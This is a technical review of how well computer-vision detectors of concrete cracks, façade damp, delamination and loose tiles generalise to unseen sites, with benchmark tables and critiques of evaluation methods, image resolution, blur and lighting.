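Four of the collections show asphalt. CrackTree260 contains ordinary photographs, CRACK500 contains phone photographs, and CFD is the set of 118 phone photographs of Beijing roads. Zhang and colleagues describe CrackLS315 as line-camera images taken under laser light at 1 mm per pixel. The fifth, S2DS, shows concrete at real inspection sites. The next table gives IoU in per cent, with own-set scores in italics.

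| Trained on | Tested on CrackTree260 | CRACK500 | CrackLS315 | CFD | S2DS | Mean of unseen sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrackTree260 | *38.2* | 32.8 | 27.9 | 34.8 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| CRACK500 | 22.8 | *58.1* | 20.8 | 47.7 | 39.5 | 32.7 |
| CrackLS315 | 31.2 | 31.0 | *36.0* | 34.5 | 24.9 | 30.4 |
| CFD | 10.3 | 40.0 | 10.3 | – | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| S2DS | 16.7 | 37.9 | 14.0 | 36.2 | – | 26.2 |

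The own-set scores for CFD and S2DS average 52.6%. Across all five collections, detectors average 47.5% on their own set and 28.2% on unseen ones, a relative drop of roughly two fifths.

Each training set was small, with about 400 patches of 256 by 256 pixels, or 94 images for CFD. The test sets held about 50 patches (24 images for CFD), so individual scores in the table are uncertain. Because the team centred the patches on cracks, the scores measure how well a detector outlines a crack that is present, but indicate little about how often it would mark a clean wall.

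The worst transfers are from CFD to CrackTree260 and CrackLS315, both at 10.3%. But the same detector, trained on CFD, reached 40.0% on CRACK500, so it had clearly learned something about cracks.

Earlier work gives milder-looking figures for the same kind of test. Asadi and colleagues cite a network with a mean IoU of 80.4% on CrackTree and 87% on DeepCrack, but only 65.3% when trained on DeepCrack and tested on CrackTree, and 58.5% the other way round. If that mean covers both cracks and background, as it commonly does, the background IoU is nearly 100% however well the network detects cracks, and a mean of 58.5% would correspond to an IoU of only about 20% for the cracks themselves. Whether the average includes the background therefore matters when comparing transfer results.

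### Real misses, drawing habits and borrowed thresholds

Labelling style accounts for part of the loss in the table. The labels in CrackTree260 and CrackLS315 are one pixel wide, so a prediction a few pixels thick loses most of its IoU even if it follows the crack perfectly. This is why even models trained on these collections score under 40% on them.

A detector trained on CrackLS315 scores 31.2% on CrackTree260, and the reverse transfer scores 27.9%, about four fifths of what a detector trained on the target set achieves. The images differ a great deal, since one collection uses a laser-lit line camera and the other ordinary photographs. Similar labelling habits seem to have mattered more than similar photography, though both collections also show thin cracks, which may partly explain the result.

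Results on CRACK500, which has thickly drawn labels, fit the same pattern in reverse. The two detectors trained on one-pixel labels scored 31% to 33% on it, while those trained on CFD and S2DS scored 38% to 40%. Drouyer's comparison of strict and tolerant scoring, which included a network trained on CRACK500 and tested on CFD, is also consistent with this pattern.

But line width alone cannot explain the IoU of 10.3%. The CFD labels are about three pixels wide on average, which would cap the IoU near 33% on one-pixel labels. To reach 10.3% through thickness alone, the detector would have to draw every crack almost ten pixels wide along a perfect path. In the sample images that Asadi and colleagues show, the CFD detector also missed parts of the cracks in CrackTree260, breaking them into fragments and leaving out whole stretches.

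The detector may be missing thin cracks in particular. When the team trained on synthetic images that kept the look of the CFD roads but copied crack widths and densities from a tenth of CrackTree260's training labels, the score on CrackTree260 rose to 34.8%, close to the 38.2% from training on CrackTree260 itself. The road surface was evidently not the main obstacle. The experiment cannot show whether CrackTree260's cracks are really thinner or annotators just drew them thinner, because the synthetic images changed both together.

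A third possible cause is a detection threshold carried over from the training data. Suppose that cracks score around 0.8 on the roads a detector was trained on and around 0.4 on new ones, while sound surface stays near 0.1. The detector would miss almost all the new cracks at the old threshold of 0.5 but find nearly all of them at 0.25. If joints and stains on the new surface also score 0.4, no threshold can separate them from the cracks, and the detector needs more training.

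Asadi and colleagues tuned each threshold on validation images from the training collection and kept it for the other four collections. An owner without labelled site images would have to do the same, so the table fairly represents that situation. It may overstate how much the detectors' ability to recognise cracks declined, since a poorly suited threshold could also lower the scores. The published results do not include scores with thresholds tuned on each target set, which would separate the two effects.

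### Training on many collections at once

A detector trained on only one collection is the worst case. Rostami and colleagues instead trained seven established networks on the 22,158 training images of OmniCrack30k, which come from 20 collections. They then ran a zero-shot test, meaning one without further training, on three other collections: Road420 (420 images), Facade390 (390) and Concrete3k (3,000).

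The results are far better than in the single-collection transfers. DeepLabv3+, a general segmentation network, averaged an F1-score of 61.7% on the three unseen sets, against 56.5% on OmniCrack30k's own test images. In 2026, Rostami and colleagues adapted four sizes of Segment Anything 2. The largest was the best of the newer models, averaging 71.0%, with an IoU between 52% and 57% on each of the three sets. Asadi and colleagues' detectors averaged 28% on unseen sets. The two experiments used different networks and test images, so the gap does not cleanly measure the effect of more varied training data, but variety probably explains part of it.

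The results behind these averages are very uneven. The next table lists the seven established networks in order of recall on OmniCrack30k, again in per cent. Two networks are called DeepCrack, so the table identifies each by its first author.

| Network | Precision, own test set | Recall, own test set | F1, Road420 | F1, Facade390 | F1, Concrete3k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 71.0 | 44.0 | 30.6 | 69.0 | 63.9 |
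| DeepCrack (Liu) | 67.5 | 44.9 | 34.7 | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| CrackFormer | 48.6 | 48.3 | 46.8 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
| DeepLabv3+, 50 layers | 57.9 | 52.9 | 52.9 | 56.7 | 73.9 |
| DeepLabv3+, 101 layers | 60.0 | 53.4 | 51.7 | 58.9 | 74.5 |
| DeepCrack (Zou) | 62.0 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 64.5 | 68.9 |
| SegFormer | 58.8 | 61.3 | 58.4 | 53.4 | 69.3 |

U-Net averages 54.5% on the unseen sets, almost the same as its 54.3% on OmniCrack30k. However, it scored 30.6% on roads and 69.0% on façades, so the similar averages do not mean that it transfers without loss to every type of structure.

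On Road420, the networks' F1-scores rise almost in step with their recall on their own test sets, so those that miss many cracks in their own tests do worst. On Facade390, F1-scores instead follow precision, and the networks with few false detections in their own tests do best. This may be because façades have more lines that look like cracks, which would cause more false detections by networks that mark cracks freely, but seven networks are too few to establish the cause. Some of the differences between networks may only reflect where their thresholds happened to be set. A buyer needs both precision and recall, because the F1-score does not show the balance between them.

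The overall benchmark score was a poor predictor of performance on individual unseen datasets. SegFormer had the best F1-score of the seven on OmniCrack30k, 60.0%, but the second worst on façades. Rostami and colleagues also trained a second version of U-Net by adjusting only 55,000 of its 32.5 million parameters. The two versions scored 54.3% and 54.8% on OmniCrack30k, but on Road420 the second scored 52.7%, 22 points higher than the first.

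Newer and larger models reduce these swings but don't remove them. Among the four sizes of Segment Anything 2, the largest was best on OmniCrack30k and on roads, with 72.5% on Road420. On façades it scored 68.6%, slightly behind the fully trained U-Net and well behind the second-largest version, which scored 75.0% there but was the weakest of the four on roads, at 62.4%. An owner surveying a concrete façade would do better to rank models by their scores on the unseen collection most like that façade than by their average scores.

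## Façade defects and damp

Façades crack, but they also have damp patches, peeling paint and loose render, whose edges are vague or hidden. *Aligned Radiometric RGB–Thermal Fusion for UAV Facade Anomaly Screening* (Yang, Li and Liang, 2026) reports one of the few façade tests that keep whole inspection projects out of the training data. The detector located windows well on unfamiliar buildings but did very badly on defects.

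The team flew a DJI Mavic 3 Thermal, a drone with colour and thermal cameras, at five projects and kept 674 pairs of colour and thermal images. They drew boxes around three ordinary building parts and five kinds of defect, including delamination. They trained the detector four times on 418 to 587 pairs, each time holding out one project (two in the last round) for testing. The table gives the AP for each category at an IoU of 0.5.

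| Category | Boxes | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 1,829 | 82.1% |
| Vent | 435 | 62.9% |
| Air-conditioning unit | 199 | 52.6% |
| Paint peeling | 403 | 14.1% |
| Delamination | 1,099 | 9.3% |
| Surface crack | 1,578 | 1.7% |
| Water seepage | 2,099 | 1.7% |
| Efflorescence | 109 | 0.3% |

An AP of 1.7% is very low, roughly what a detector would score if it found one crack in ten and five of every six of its marks were wrong.

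The mean over all categories is 29.4%, but the three building parts (windows, vents and air conditioners) average 66% and the five defects average 5%. Nearly nine tenths of the mean therefore comes from the building parts. A supplier who quotes a single mAP for façades should be asked which categories it includes.

A much larger detector, ICAFusion, reached a mean of 38.2% on the same four tests. Yang and colleagues don't break this score down by category, but even if ICAFusion's whole lead came from the defects, its average on them would be only about 20%.

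### Why the defect scores are so low

A shortage of labelled examples can't fully explain the results, since water seepage has the most boxes of any category and air-conditioning units reached 52.6% with only 199 boxes. The variety of buildings probably matters more. All 2,099 seepage boxes come from at most five projects, and each round trained on three or four of them. Windows look much the same across buildings, while damp patches look different depending on the paint, render and dirt. Efflorescence and paint peeling each occurred in only three of the four test groups, so their scores are especially uncertain.

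Box scoring also penalises detectors when defects have no clear edges. If a detector's box sits inside the annotator's box round a damp patch but is 30% smaller in width and height, the IoU is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and the result counts as both a false detection and a missed patch. Two careful people could easily disagree by that much about where a stain ends, and they could also disagree about whether two neighbouring patches need one box or two. Thin cracks have a similar problem, because a box only a few pixels high can fail the overlap rule if it is slightly misplaced.

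The score may therefore be low partly because the 0.5 rule rejects marks that an inspector would accept. A looser rule, such as accepting any overlap, would show how many marks this affects, but Yang and colleagues report results only for the 0.5 rule and stricter ones.

Cracks were also harder to detect because the colour photographs lost resolution. To align them with the thermal images, the team warped each one from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels onto a 640 by 512 grid. If both cameras saw the same width of wall, about six colour pixels across would merge into one. Their fields of view differ, so the real loss is uncertain, but many fine cracks must have faded or disappeared. Every detector in the comparison received these reduced images, so the crack score is weak evidence of how a detector would perform on full-resolution tiles.

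Yang and colleagues also reported no control test of the same detector on new photographs of buildings in its training set, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the change of building and how much from the task itself. Seepage detection might be poor even on those buildings. The results do support the narrower conclusion that a few hundred reduced images from a handful of projects were not enough to train a detector that finds damp, cracks or loose layers on a new project.

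### What the thermal camera added

A thermal camera records a temperature for every pixel. Yang and colleagues added these temperatures to the detector's input as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, and compared three ways of encoding them.

The simplest encoding is the preview picture the camera makes for human viewers, which represents the whole scene in 256 shades. In a scene that runs from 10 °C to 60 °C, each shade covers about 0.2 °C, so a patch 0.3 °C warmer than its surroundings differs by one or two shades. The second encoding scales the measured temperatures directly, without rounding them to 256 shades. The third subtracts a weighted average of the surrounding temperatures from each pixel, which leaves only local differences. It then scales the result so that 0.5 means the same temperature as the surroundings and higher values are warmer.

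The team compared these on a single split, with two projects and 130 image pairs held out. The AP figures are in per cent.

| Input | Delamination | Water seepage | Mean of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.0 | under 0.1 | 28.1 |
| Colour and thermal preview | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 20.6 |
| Colour and scaled temperatures | 2.1 | under 0.1 | 23.5 |
| Colour and local differences | 7.3 | under 0.1 | 28.1 |

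Local differences made some delaminations detectable, but the mean across categories did not change, so the other categories together must have lost about as much as delamination gained. The mean fell from 16.4% to 14.5% when averaged over stricter overlap rules. Two of the three encodings made the detector clearly worse overall.

The zero for colour images may partly reflect how Yang and colleagues labelled the data. They describe the boxes but mention no tapping survey, so the annotators presumably found many delaminations by looking at the thermal images. A detector without thermal images would then have had little chance of matching the labels.

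None of the encodings recovered seepage. Yang and colleagues suggest that a wet patch is so broad that the averaging absorbs it into the background. That could explain why local differences failed, but directly scaled temperatures preserve broad patches and also failed. Perhaps the wet areas were not much cooler than the dry ones when the drone flew.

In another experiment, the team shifted the thermal images horizontally and vertically by 15 pixels and measured the average thermal contrast inside the boxes. For delamination, it fell to 77% of its original value, as expected if the warm or cool spots had been inside the boxes. For seepage, it rose slightly, to 103.5%. This could be because the damp patches were large enough to still fill the boxes after the shift, or because the contrast in those boxes had little to do with water.

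### Façade and roof studies with higher scores

*Synergistic Perception and Generative Recomposition* reports an mAP of 67.7% under the same overlap rule for drone photographs of residential buildings. All six of its categories are faults or dirt, so windows do not raise the average. Its system runs several detectors and has a general AI model choose among their boxes, which adds only two percentage points to the 65.7% that a single ordinary detector reached.

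The choice of images probably explains much of the gap between this score and the 5% average on defects in the project-held-out test. The researchers had filtered out cluttered scenes, and they scored the system on a curated set of 300 images. They say experts checked the labels for that set but don't mention separating training and test images by building. The score therefore indicates how the system might do on other tidy photographs of the same group of buildings, but it is weak evidence about buildings outside that group, especially in cluttered scenes. Even on the curated images, the detectors mistook structural edges for cracks, and spalls for degraded plaster.

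The crack results in that paper need more caution. To make the ground-truth masks, the team ran several crack models on the photographs, merged everything that any of them had marked, and had two civil engineers correct the result. The finished system also merges the marks of several crack models, so part of its agreement with the masks, an IoU of 67.0%, comes from the similarity of the two methods.

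Without retraining, the individual crack models found very different shares of the labelled crack pixels on these façades. An older U-Net found 22%, two versions of the transformer SegFormer found 23% and 24%, and YOLOv8-crack-seg found 81%. The 81% may be too high because the team also used YOLOv8-crack-seg to help draw the labels. However, it used SegFormer and the U-Net for this too, and their results were still low.

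For flat roofs, *TileNet* reaches 94.4% accuracy on tiles from photographs not used in training. The researchers warn that consecutive drone photographs overlap, so the same piece of roof can appear in both training and test images. They expect accuracy to drop slightly if the images are split by roof, which they have not yet tried. They also removed images that contained walls, vehicles or rooftop machinery. The result shows that the network can classify unobstructed sections of a familiar type of roof in photographs much like those it was trained on.

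The network's error rates are more informative than its accuracy. It found 92.0% of the defective tiles and wrongly marked 3.8% of the sound ones. Each photograph is divided into 36 tiles, so a photograph of a sound roof would produce about 1.4 false alarms on average. Stones and twigs caused false alarms, and most of the missed defects were thin cracks.

*Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?* (2026) describes a benchmark merged from 12 public façade and crack collections. The benchmark excludes near-duplicate images, but different photographs of the same wall can remain, as in OmniCrack30k. It also excludes irrelevant clutter, which a site survey would contain.

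*FORTRESS* (2025) reports F1-scores for its segmentation network of 75.1% on façades, 74.2% on bridges and 72.8% on tunnels, in what it calls a cross-dataset evaluation. Such similar scores are surprising, because the networks trained on OmniCrack30k performed unevenly on roads and façades. An owner should check whether the network was trained on any images from the façade collection before treating the 75.1% as performance on unseen buildings.

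Suppliers may also cite past jobs as evidence. *Detection Method and Application of Apparent Diseases on Building External Walls* (Jin, Zhao and Yang, 2026) cites the use of its detector in several residential communities around Chengdu as proof that it generalises. Field use can show that software works on real photographs and produces plausible marks, but it shows accuracy only if somebody separately examined the same walls and counted the defects the detector missed.

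### What a photograph can show about damp

Walls normally contain a good deal of moisture without coming to harm. In *Deep Learning for Detecting Building Defects Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Perez, Tah and Mosavi (2019) use "dampness" only for moisture that people can see or feel, or that damages the decoration or the building fabric. Most dampness has one of three causes. Condensation forms when warm indoor air meets a cold surface. Rain gets in through exposed or neglected parts, such as roofs, chimneys and parapets. Rising damp is ground water that porous masonry draws up into the foot of a wall.

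Stains consist of dirt or dissolved material and can remain visible long after a wall has dried, as can efflorescence and mould. Paint that blistered during a leak stays blistered. In a photograph, a leak repaired last year can therefore look the same as an active one.

A wall may also be wet without visible signs, because the leak is recent or because paint, plaster or tiles hide the masonry. Porous materials look darker when wet, since water in the pores reduces the light they scatter back. But shade, dirt and old paint also darken a wall, and a wet surface may only be the result of recent rain.

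*TileNet* illustrates this difficulty with flat roofs. A roof that is damp after a shower is healthy, while one where water stands for long periods is deteriorating, and the two look alike in ordinary photographs. A second flight after a few dry days could tell them apart, but more training on single photographs cannot, because a single photograph doesn't show how long the water stays.

The position of a stain helps an inspector guess its cause. A tide mark along the foot of a wall suggests rising damp, and a streak below a parapet suggests rain. A small image tile contains neither the ground nor the parapet. Even when the whole wall is visible, the stain may be some distance from the leak, and finding the source sometimes requires removing layers of the building.

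### What the damp detectors were checked against

Besides Perez and colleagues, two more recent teams have trained damp detectors. Alves dos Santos, Lescano and colleagues (2025) describe theirs in *Mapping stains on flat roofs using semantic segmentation based on deep learning*. Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used thermal images of temple walls in *Automated Wall Moisture Detection in Heritage Sites Based on Convolutional Neural Network*.

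| Study | Images | Result | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | 2,622 tiles from phones, cameras and the internet | 87.5% accuracy on 732 test tiles | Labels for visible damage |
| Alves dos Santos and colleagues | 126 drone photographs of nine roofs at one site | Precision 79.7%, recall 67.8%, IoU 57.7% | Dark stains marked by a specialist |
| Chu and colleagues | Colour and thermal images, mainly of one temple | 91.2% accuracy on 100 image pairs | Experts' reading of the images |

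None of the three teams describes checking its labels with a moisture meter. The scores measure agreement with people who looked at pictures, not how often the marked places were wet.

Perez and colleagues' 2019 classifier, now outdated, sorted image tiles into mould, stain, paint deterioration and normal. It scored 98.9% on the validation images but 87.5% on the separate test tiles. Their per-class counts add up to 652 correct out of 732, or 89.1%, so one of their figures is slightly wrong.

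The network classified all 183 normal tiles correctly and mistook only one of the 549 damaged tiles for normal. Nearly all its errors confused one type of damage with another, such as 31 stains classified as paint deterioration. That would be excellent for a first pass that only has to find damage. However, the team had chosen tiles with plainly visible damage of a single type and left out very dark and very bright images, so the test lacked the faint stains and difficult light that would challenge a first pass most.

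Alves dos Santos and colleagues studied the long flat roofs of the Brazilian Army headquarters in Brasília. They distinguished light stains, which puddles leave as they dry, from dark ones, which suggest constant moisture, dirt and biological growth. A specialist marked only the dark stains, following the procedure for an on-site inspection after rain. The detector then had to mark the same areas pixel by pixel.

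A recall of 67.8% means that the detector missed about a third of the stained area. Some of this may be disagreement about blurred edges, and some may be whole stains. The detector also mistook pieces of glass, discarded air-conditioning parts and debris for stains. Errors clustered near parapets and drains, where water often stands, and the team suspects that the detector had partly learned the surroundings of stains instead of the stains.

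The test's design limits what it shows about other roofs. The team selected 126 of 766 photographs, all with stains, so the scores do not measure how often the detector would mark a clean roof. They split the photographs into ten folds but did not describe keeping photographs of the same roof together, so the detector may have been tested on roofs that were also in its training data. At the lower flying height of 22 m, each photograph covered a width of about 29 m. After the team shrank it to 512 pixels across, one pixel covered nearly 6 cm of roof. That is adequate for mapping large stains but far too coarse for finding the split or open seam that might be letting the water in.

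### When thermal images help

In a thermal image, wet masonry usually looks cooler than dry masonry of the same material. Evaporation draws heat from the surface, and the water in the wall makes it slower to warm in the sun. Both effects depend on the weather. Little water evaporates in still, humid air, and after heavy rain the whole wall may be wet, so a leak no longer stands out. After sunset a wet area may cool more slowly than the dry wall around it, which shrinks the difference and can reverse it.

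The air gap behind a delaminated layer slows the flow of heat into the wall, so the layer becomes warmer than its surroundings in the sun and cooler after dark. In between, the contrast disappears for a while, and a façade that gets no sun may never show much. Because the contrast reverses, Yang and colleagues built an encoding that treats warm and cool spots alike. They list surface material, sunshine, recent weather, time of day and camera stability among the factors that affect an aerial thermal survey. An image with no warm or cool spots is therefore weak evidence of a sound wall unless the conditions were right for spots to appear.

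Chu and colleagues chose favourable conditions to photograph the red walls of the Tainan Confucian Temple in Taiwan. The walls are brick under pigmented lime plaster, and nobody can judge by eye whether they are damp. The team took the photographs on 21 and 22 July 2022, two hot days without rain, in the morning, at noon, in the afternoon and in the evening. They worked from 2 to 3 m away, with the camera almost square to the wall.

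The system uses one network to find red wall in the colour image and another to look for damp in the matching part of the thermal image. A patch counts as damp wall if both scores exceed 50%. On its own, the thermal network averaged 97.3% in cross-validation. The wall-finding network averaged 93.7%. The complete system scored lower, at 91.18%, partly because it misclassified patches that were half wall and half something else. That figure cannot be a share of 100 whole image pairs, so it was presumably calculated over smaller areas.

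The human experts took an hour to assess the same 100 pairs that the system processed in three seconds, and their accuracy is listed as 100%. Their reading seems to have served as the ground truth, which would make the system's 91.2% accuracy a rate of agreement with them. If shade, a repair in a different material or a draught had made a patch look cool, and the experts had mistaken it for damp, the system would have been marked correct for making the same mistake.

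An independent check with surface readings should have been possible. Chu and colleagues cite earlier work on façades in which moisture maps often matched the cool zones in thermal images. Drilling out samples would have damaged the protected building they were working on, but surface readings would have left the plaster intact.

Nearly all the evidence comes from one kind of wall. The team added thermal images from a second historic house to the training data, but did not report a test that kept either building out of training. They also note that the method does not suit highly reflective materials, because the camera picks up heat reflected from elsewhere. Metal cladding, glazed tiles and glass are likely to cause trouble. On similar plastered walls, in dry summer weather and at close range, the system could save experts a great deal of time reading thermal images. The Tainan results are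 not evidence that it would reach 91% on drone images of mixed cladding taken in autumn.

### Tiles that look sound

A tile can come loose from the wall without any visible crack or misaligned joint, because the gap is behind it. Software can detect a tile that has slipped, cracked or fallen off, but by then the hazard is well advanced. Thermal images sometimes reveal the gap, but an average precision (AP) of 9.3% for delamination on unfamiliar projects is too low to justify skipping a physical check.

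Inspectors tap tiles to find hollow ones, as they do with delaminated concrete. A loose tile vibrates over the gap behind it and sounds different from a well-bonded tile, which passes the blow into the wall. The method requires a person or device to reach the tile and strike it.

In *Integrating acoustic tapping with a UAV platform for tile condition classification*, Miranda, Reza and colleagues (2026) examined whether a drone could check tiles by tapping them. They glued tiles to concrete blocks in a laboratory, with adhesive on only half of one tile's area to imitate a failing bond. A motor swung a steel ball against the tiles, and a microphone 30 cm away recorded the sound. Software reduced each recording to a few numbers and classified the tap as good or bad. With everything still, it classified all 77 test taps correctly.

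The team then mounted the tapping device on a platform that rocked once every two seconds, a rhythm they had measured on a real drone. Accuracy was 99% when the platform rocked by one degree, 77% at three degrees and 72% at five. The ball struck less firmly as the platform moved, which made the sounds quieter and more varied. At five degrees the software classed 47 of 97 taps on the badly bonded tile as well bonded, and misjudged 6 of 96 on the good one. Filtering the recordings by their sound energy brought accuracy back above 98%.

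This is a promising result, but only a laboratory one. The training and test taps came from the same specimens, and the platform had no propellers, whose noise and air currents would disturb a real flight. Other teams have tried drone-mounted hammers, and Miranda and colleagues mention one with a microphone that found defects about 100 mm deep. Tiles of other sizes, thicker adhesive and slightly weakened bonds may sound different, so the software would need checking against hand tapping on each type of façade. Until someone does that, a photographic survey of a tiled façade can show which tiles are visibly damaged, but not which of the others are loose.

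## Why detectors fail on site

Detectors also miss visible damage and mark damage where there is none. Some of these errors occur because the camera didn't record enough detail, and retraining the detector can't fix those. Sharper photographs won't help if the detector mistakes a mortar joint for a crack.

### Too few pixels across the crack

A camera with a 35 mm lens and 4.4 µm sensor pixels, placed 5 m from the wall, has a ground sampling distance of 5,000 mm × 0.0044 mm ÷ 35 mm, or 0.63 mm per pixel. The table applies the same formula to a crack 0.3 mm wide, the width at which Wisconsin DOT moves a crack in ordinary reinforced concrete out of the mildest condition state.

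| Distance | Image width given to the detector | One pixel covers | Width of the crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4,000 pixels | 0.63 mm | 0.5 pixels |
| 5 m | 640 pixels | 3.9 mm | 0.08 pixels |
| 1.5 m | 4,000 pixels | 0.19 mm | 1.6 pixels |
| 1.5 m | 640 pixels | 1.2 mm | 0.25 pixels |

A crack appears about three times as wide in a photograph taken from 1.5 m as in one taken from 5 m. Shrinking the closer photograph to 640 pixels makes the crack narrower than in the full-size photograph from 5 m.

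Once a crack is narrower than a pixel, it looks fainter the narrower it gets, because the pixel averages the dark crack with the pale concrete beside it. If the concrete has a brightness of 150 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 and the crack 50, a crack half a pixel wide lowers that pixel to about 100, which is easy to see. A crack 0.08 pixels wide lowers it to about 142, and the texture of ordinary concrete varies by more than that drop of 8.

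Flying closer, at 1.5 m, narrows the strip each photograph shows from 2.5 m to 75 cm, so the survey needs about eleven times as many photographs. The alternative is a longer lens, but that also magnifies the effect of any drone shake. Li and colleagues flew 5 m from a bridge and still reached 0.1 to 0.2 mm per pixel, which would take a lens of 110 to 220 mm with a 4.4 µm pixel.

Published recall mostly leaves out cracks that the camera failed to record. People usually label the same photographs that the detector analyses, so these cracks get no label and never count as misses. Facade390, the façade collection on which Rostami and colleagues tested their networks, is an example. According to *Fine-tuning vision foundation model for crack segmentation in civil infrastructures* (2023), some of its photographs are blurred and some fine cracks are hard to see because the drone had to keep a safe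 distance and drifted while hovering.

Even among labelled defects, detectors miss the small ones first. In *Saliency-Guided Deep Learning for Bridge Defect Detection in Drone Imagery*, Hebbache, Allili and colleagues (2025) shrank the CODEBRIM photographs to fit their detector and reached an mAP of 91% at an IoU of 0.5. The defects it missed were often very small or had little contrast with the surrounding concrete.

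Rostami and colleagues photographed one 1.5 mm crack from eleven distances, and their results show that the processing matters as much as the camera. Dividing each of their width estimates by the ground sampling distance gives the width of the software's mask in pixels. From 30 cm to 1.2 m, the mask stayed 20 to 23 pixels wide while the crack's width in the image fell from 20 pixels to 5, so at 1.2 m the estimate was four times the true width.

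The likely reason is that the software shrank the photographs. If it reduced them to the 256 by 256 pixels of its training images, each pixel it analysed spanned 17 to 22 pixels of the original, close to the width of the mask. In a separate test at closer range, the same software measured 0.5 mm cracks, only 7 pixels wide, as 0.55 to 0.58 mm, so 20 pixels can't be a fixed limit of the model. The recommended 0.08 mm per pixel is therefore a rough guide, and an owner should also ask at what size the detector analyses the image.

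Including a ruler in the frame is an easy way to check the calculated pixel size. In the separate test, the formula gave 0.072 mm per pixel and the ruler gave 0.069.

### Blur and low contrast

Researchers usually measure the effect of poor image quality by adding simulated faults to clear photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) established this approach with 15 image faults, including kinds of noise, blur and weather, each at five strengths. Because the faults are simulated, the original labels stay valid and any drop in the score comes from the added fault. These tests tend to apply one fault at a time, whereas a photograph taken under a bridge may be dark, blurred and slanted at once.

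*Coarse-to-fine crack cue for robust crack detection* (2025) tested three crack networks trained on the road photographs of CrackTree260. The test images came from two other road collections and from Stone331, a set of stone surfaces, and were used first unaltered and then with simulated faults. The table gives the average F1-score in per cent.

| Network | Unaltered | Out of focus | Low contrast |
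|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 87.0 | 73.9 | 66.8 |
| CrackFormer | 83.2 | 69.7 | 74.4 |
| DeepCrack (Zou) | 90.1 | 75.4 | 54.0 |

The scoring allowed an error of three pixels and used the best threshold for each test collection. These choices make the scores far higher than those of Asadi and colleagues for similar transfers. With the best threshold already in use, a badly placed one cannot explain the drops. An owner who has to fix the threshold in advance would probably see larger drops.

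DeepCrack was the best network on clean images and the worst at low contrast, so a ranking on good photographs is a poor guide to performance on bad ones. Results also differed widely between surfaces, which the averages don't show. Poor focus lowered DeepCrack's score by only 3 points on the stone images but by 32 points on CrackLS315, the laser-lit road collection, where contrast is already very low.

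The same experiment helps show whether the network missed cracks because the photograph had lost them or because it failed to use what was there. The researchers added a step that reconstructs the surface without its cracks and passes the difference to the network. This raised DeepCrack's score on the low-contrast images from 54.0% to 86.4%, so most of those cracks were still detectable. The score on the blurred images rose only from 75.4% to 81.0%, presumably because blur had destroyed more of the evidence.

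Tests on other subjects can understate how much poor image conditions affect crack detection. *COD10K-C* (2026) covers objects that, like faint cracks, blend into their background. Fog lowered the networks' scores by no more than about 3%, and changes in brightness and contrast also did little harm, but motion blur lowered one network's score by 25%. A crack two pixels wide is much easier to lose in fog than an animal that covers a tenth of the picture, which keeps its outline.

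Motion blur depends on speed, exposure and ground sampling distance. Li and colleagues used exposures of about 1/1000 of a second. A drone drifting at 0.5 m/s moves half a millimetre in that time, or about three pixels at 0.15 mm per pixel. In low light under a deck, where the camera may need 1/100 of a second, the same drift blurs the image across 33 pixels.

The direction of motion blur matters too. In *Recovering compressed images for automatic crack segmentation using generative models* (2020), movement along a crack hardly affected the network, so the study concentrated on movement across it. A drone flying sideways along a wall will therefore tend to lose vertical cracks and keep horizontal ones. Overlapping photographs give some protection, because a point that is blurred in one may be sharp in another. With the 70% forward and 50% side overlap that Li and colleagues used, each point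 on the bridge appears in six or seven photographs.

### Darkness

Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery*, trained five detectors on ordinary drone photographs of seven bridges, labelled for eight kinds of damage. They digitally darkened the 482 test photographs, adding uneven light and sensor noise. They then restored the darkened images with a network of their own and ran the same detectors again. The table gives the mAP in per cent at an IoU of 0.5.

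| Detector | Normal light | Darkened | Darkened, then restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11m | 77.2 | 31.0 | 49.2 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.1 | 27.9 | 48.1 |
| YOLOv8n | 57.2 | 32.7 | 41.7 |
| YOLOv11n | 54.9 | 27.6 | 40.6 |
| SCNet | 36.8 | 11.2 | 22.4 |

The best detector in normal light lost three fifths of its score in the dark, and restoration recovered about 40% of that loss. YOLOv8n, a much smaller network, scored 20 points lower than that detector in normal light but higher in the dark.

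The simulated darkness left between 1% and 10% of the original light, which is closer to night or the inside of a box girder than to ordinary shade. A careful operator would use a flash or a longer exposure in those conditions. The team separated training and test photographs by span or stretch of road, so both sets could include different parts of the same bridge, and the 77.2% does not measure performance on unseen bridges. The table is better evidence of how fast performance can fall than of the loss to expect on a particular day.

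Brightening a photograph so that it looks right to a person does not guarantee better detection. Two general restoration programs came equally close to the daylight originals by a standard measure of pixel error, but YOLOv11m scored 42.3% on the output of one and 31.4% on the other's, hardly better than on the dark images. Wang and colleagues also tried their method on 200 real night photographs, but they had no daylight versions for comparison and judged the results mainly by eye.

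### Shadows, slanted views, water and compression

Cracks look narrower when photographed at an angle. If the camera is 60 degrees to one side of the perpendicular, a vertical crack appears half as wide, so the 1.6-pixel crack in the earlier example would be 0.8 pixels wide. The far end of the wall is also further from the camera than the near end, so the ground sampling distance changes across the photograph.

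In *CERBERUS*, Reinman and Choi (2025) built two simulated drone inspections. Their detector found every crack on a flat wall, but in an underpass with shadows, corners and changing angles, it missed some cracks and marked seams and shadows as damage. The results show the combined effect of angle and light, but the paper doesn't report how much each contributed.

Li and colleagues tried to prepare a crack classifier for these conditions by simulating such faults at random in its training images. On SDNET2018 deck tiles, recall rose from 64.1% to 74.7%, while precision fell from 83.3% to 72.8%. Their percentages imply a test set of 304 cracked and 1,739 sound tiles, on which the new version found 32 more cracked tiles and made 46 more false calls. That may well be a worthwhile trade-off for an inspector, but it is not direct evidence of robustness, because the test tiles did not include the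 simulated faults.

Water darkens concrete, which can hide a crack, or make it stand out if the crack stays wet while the surface dries. Mundt and colleagues deliberately included wet and stained surfaces in the CODEBRIM dataset, but a single score for the whole dataset cannot show how much water reduced detection performance.

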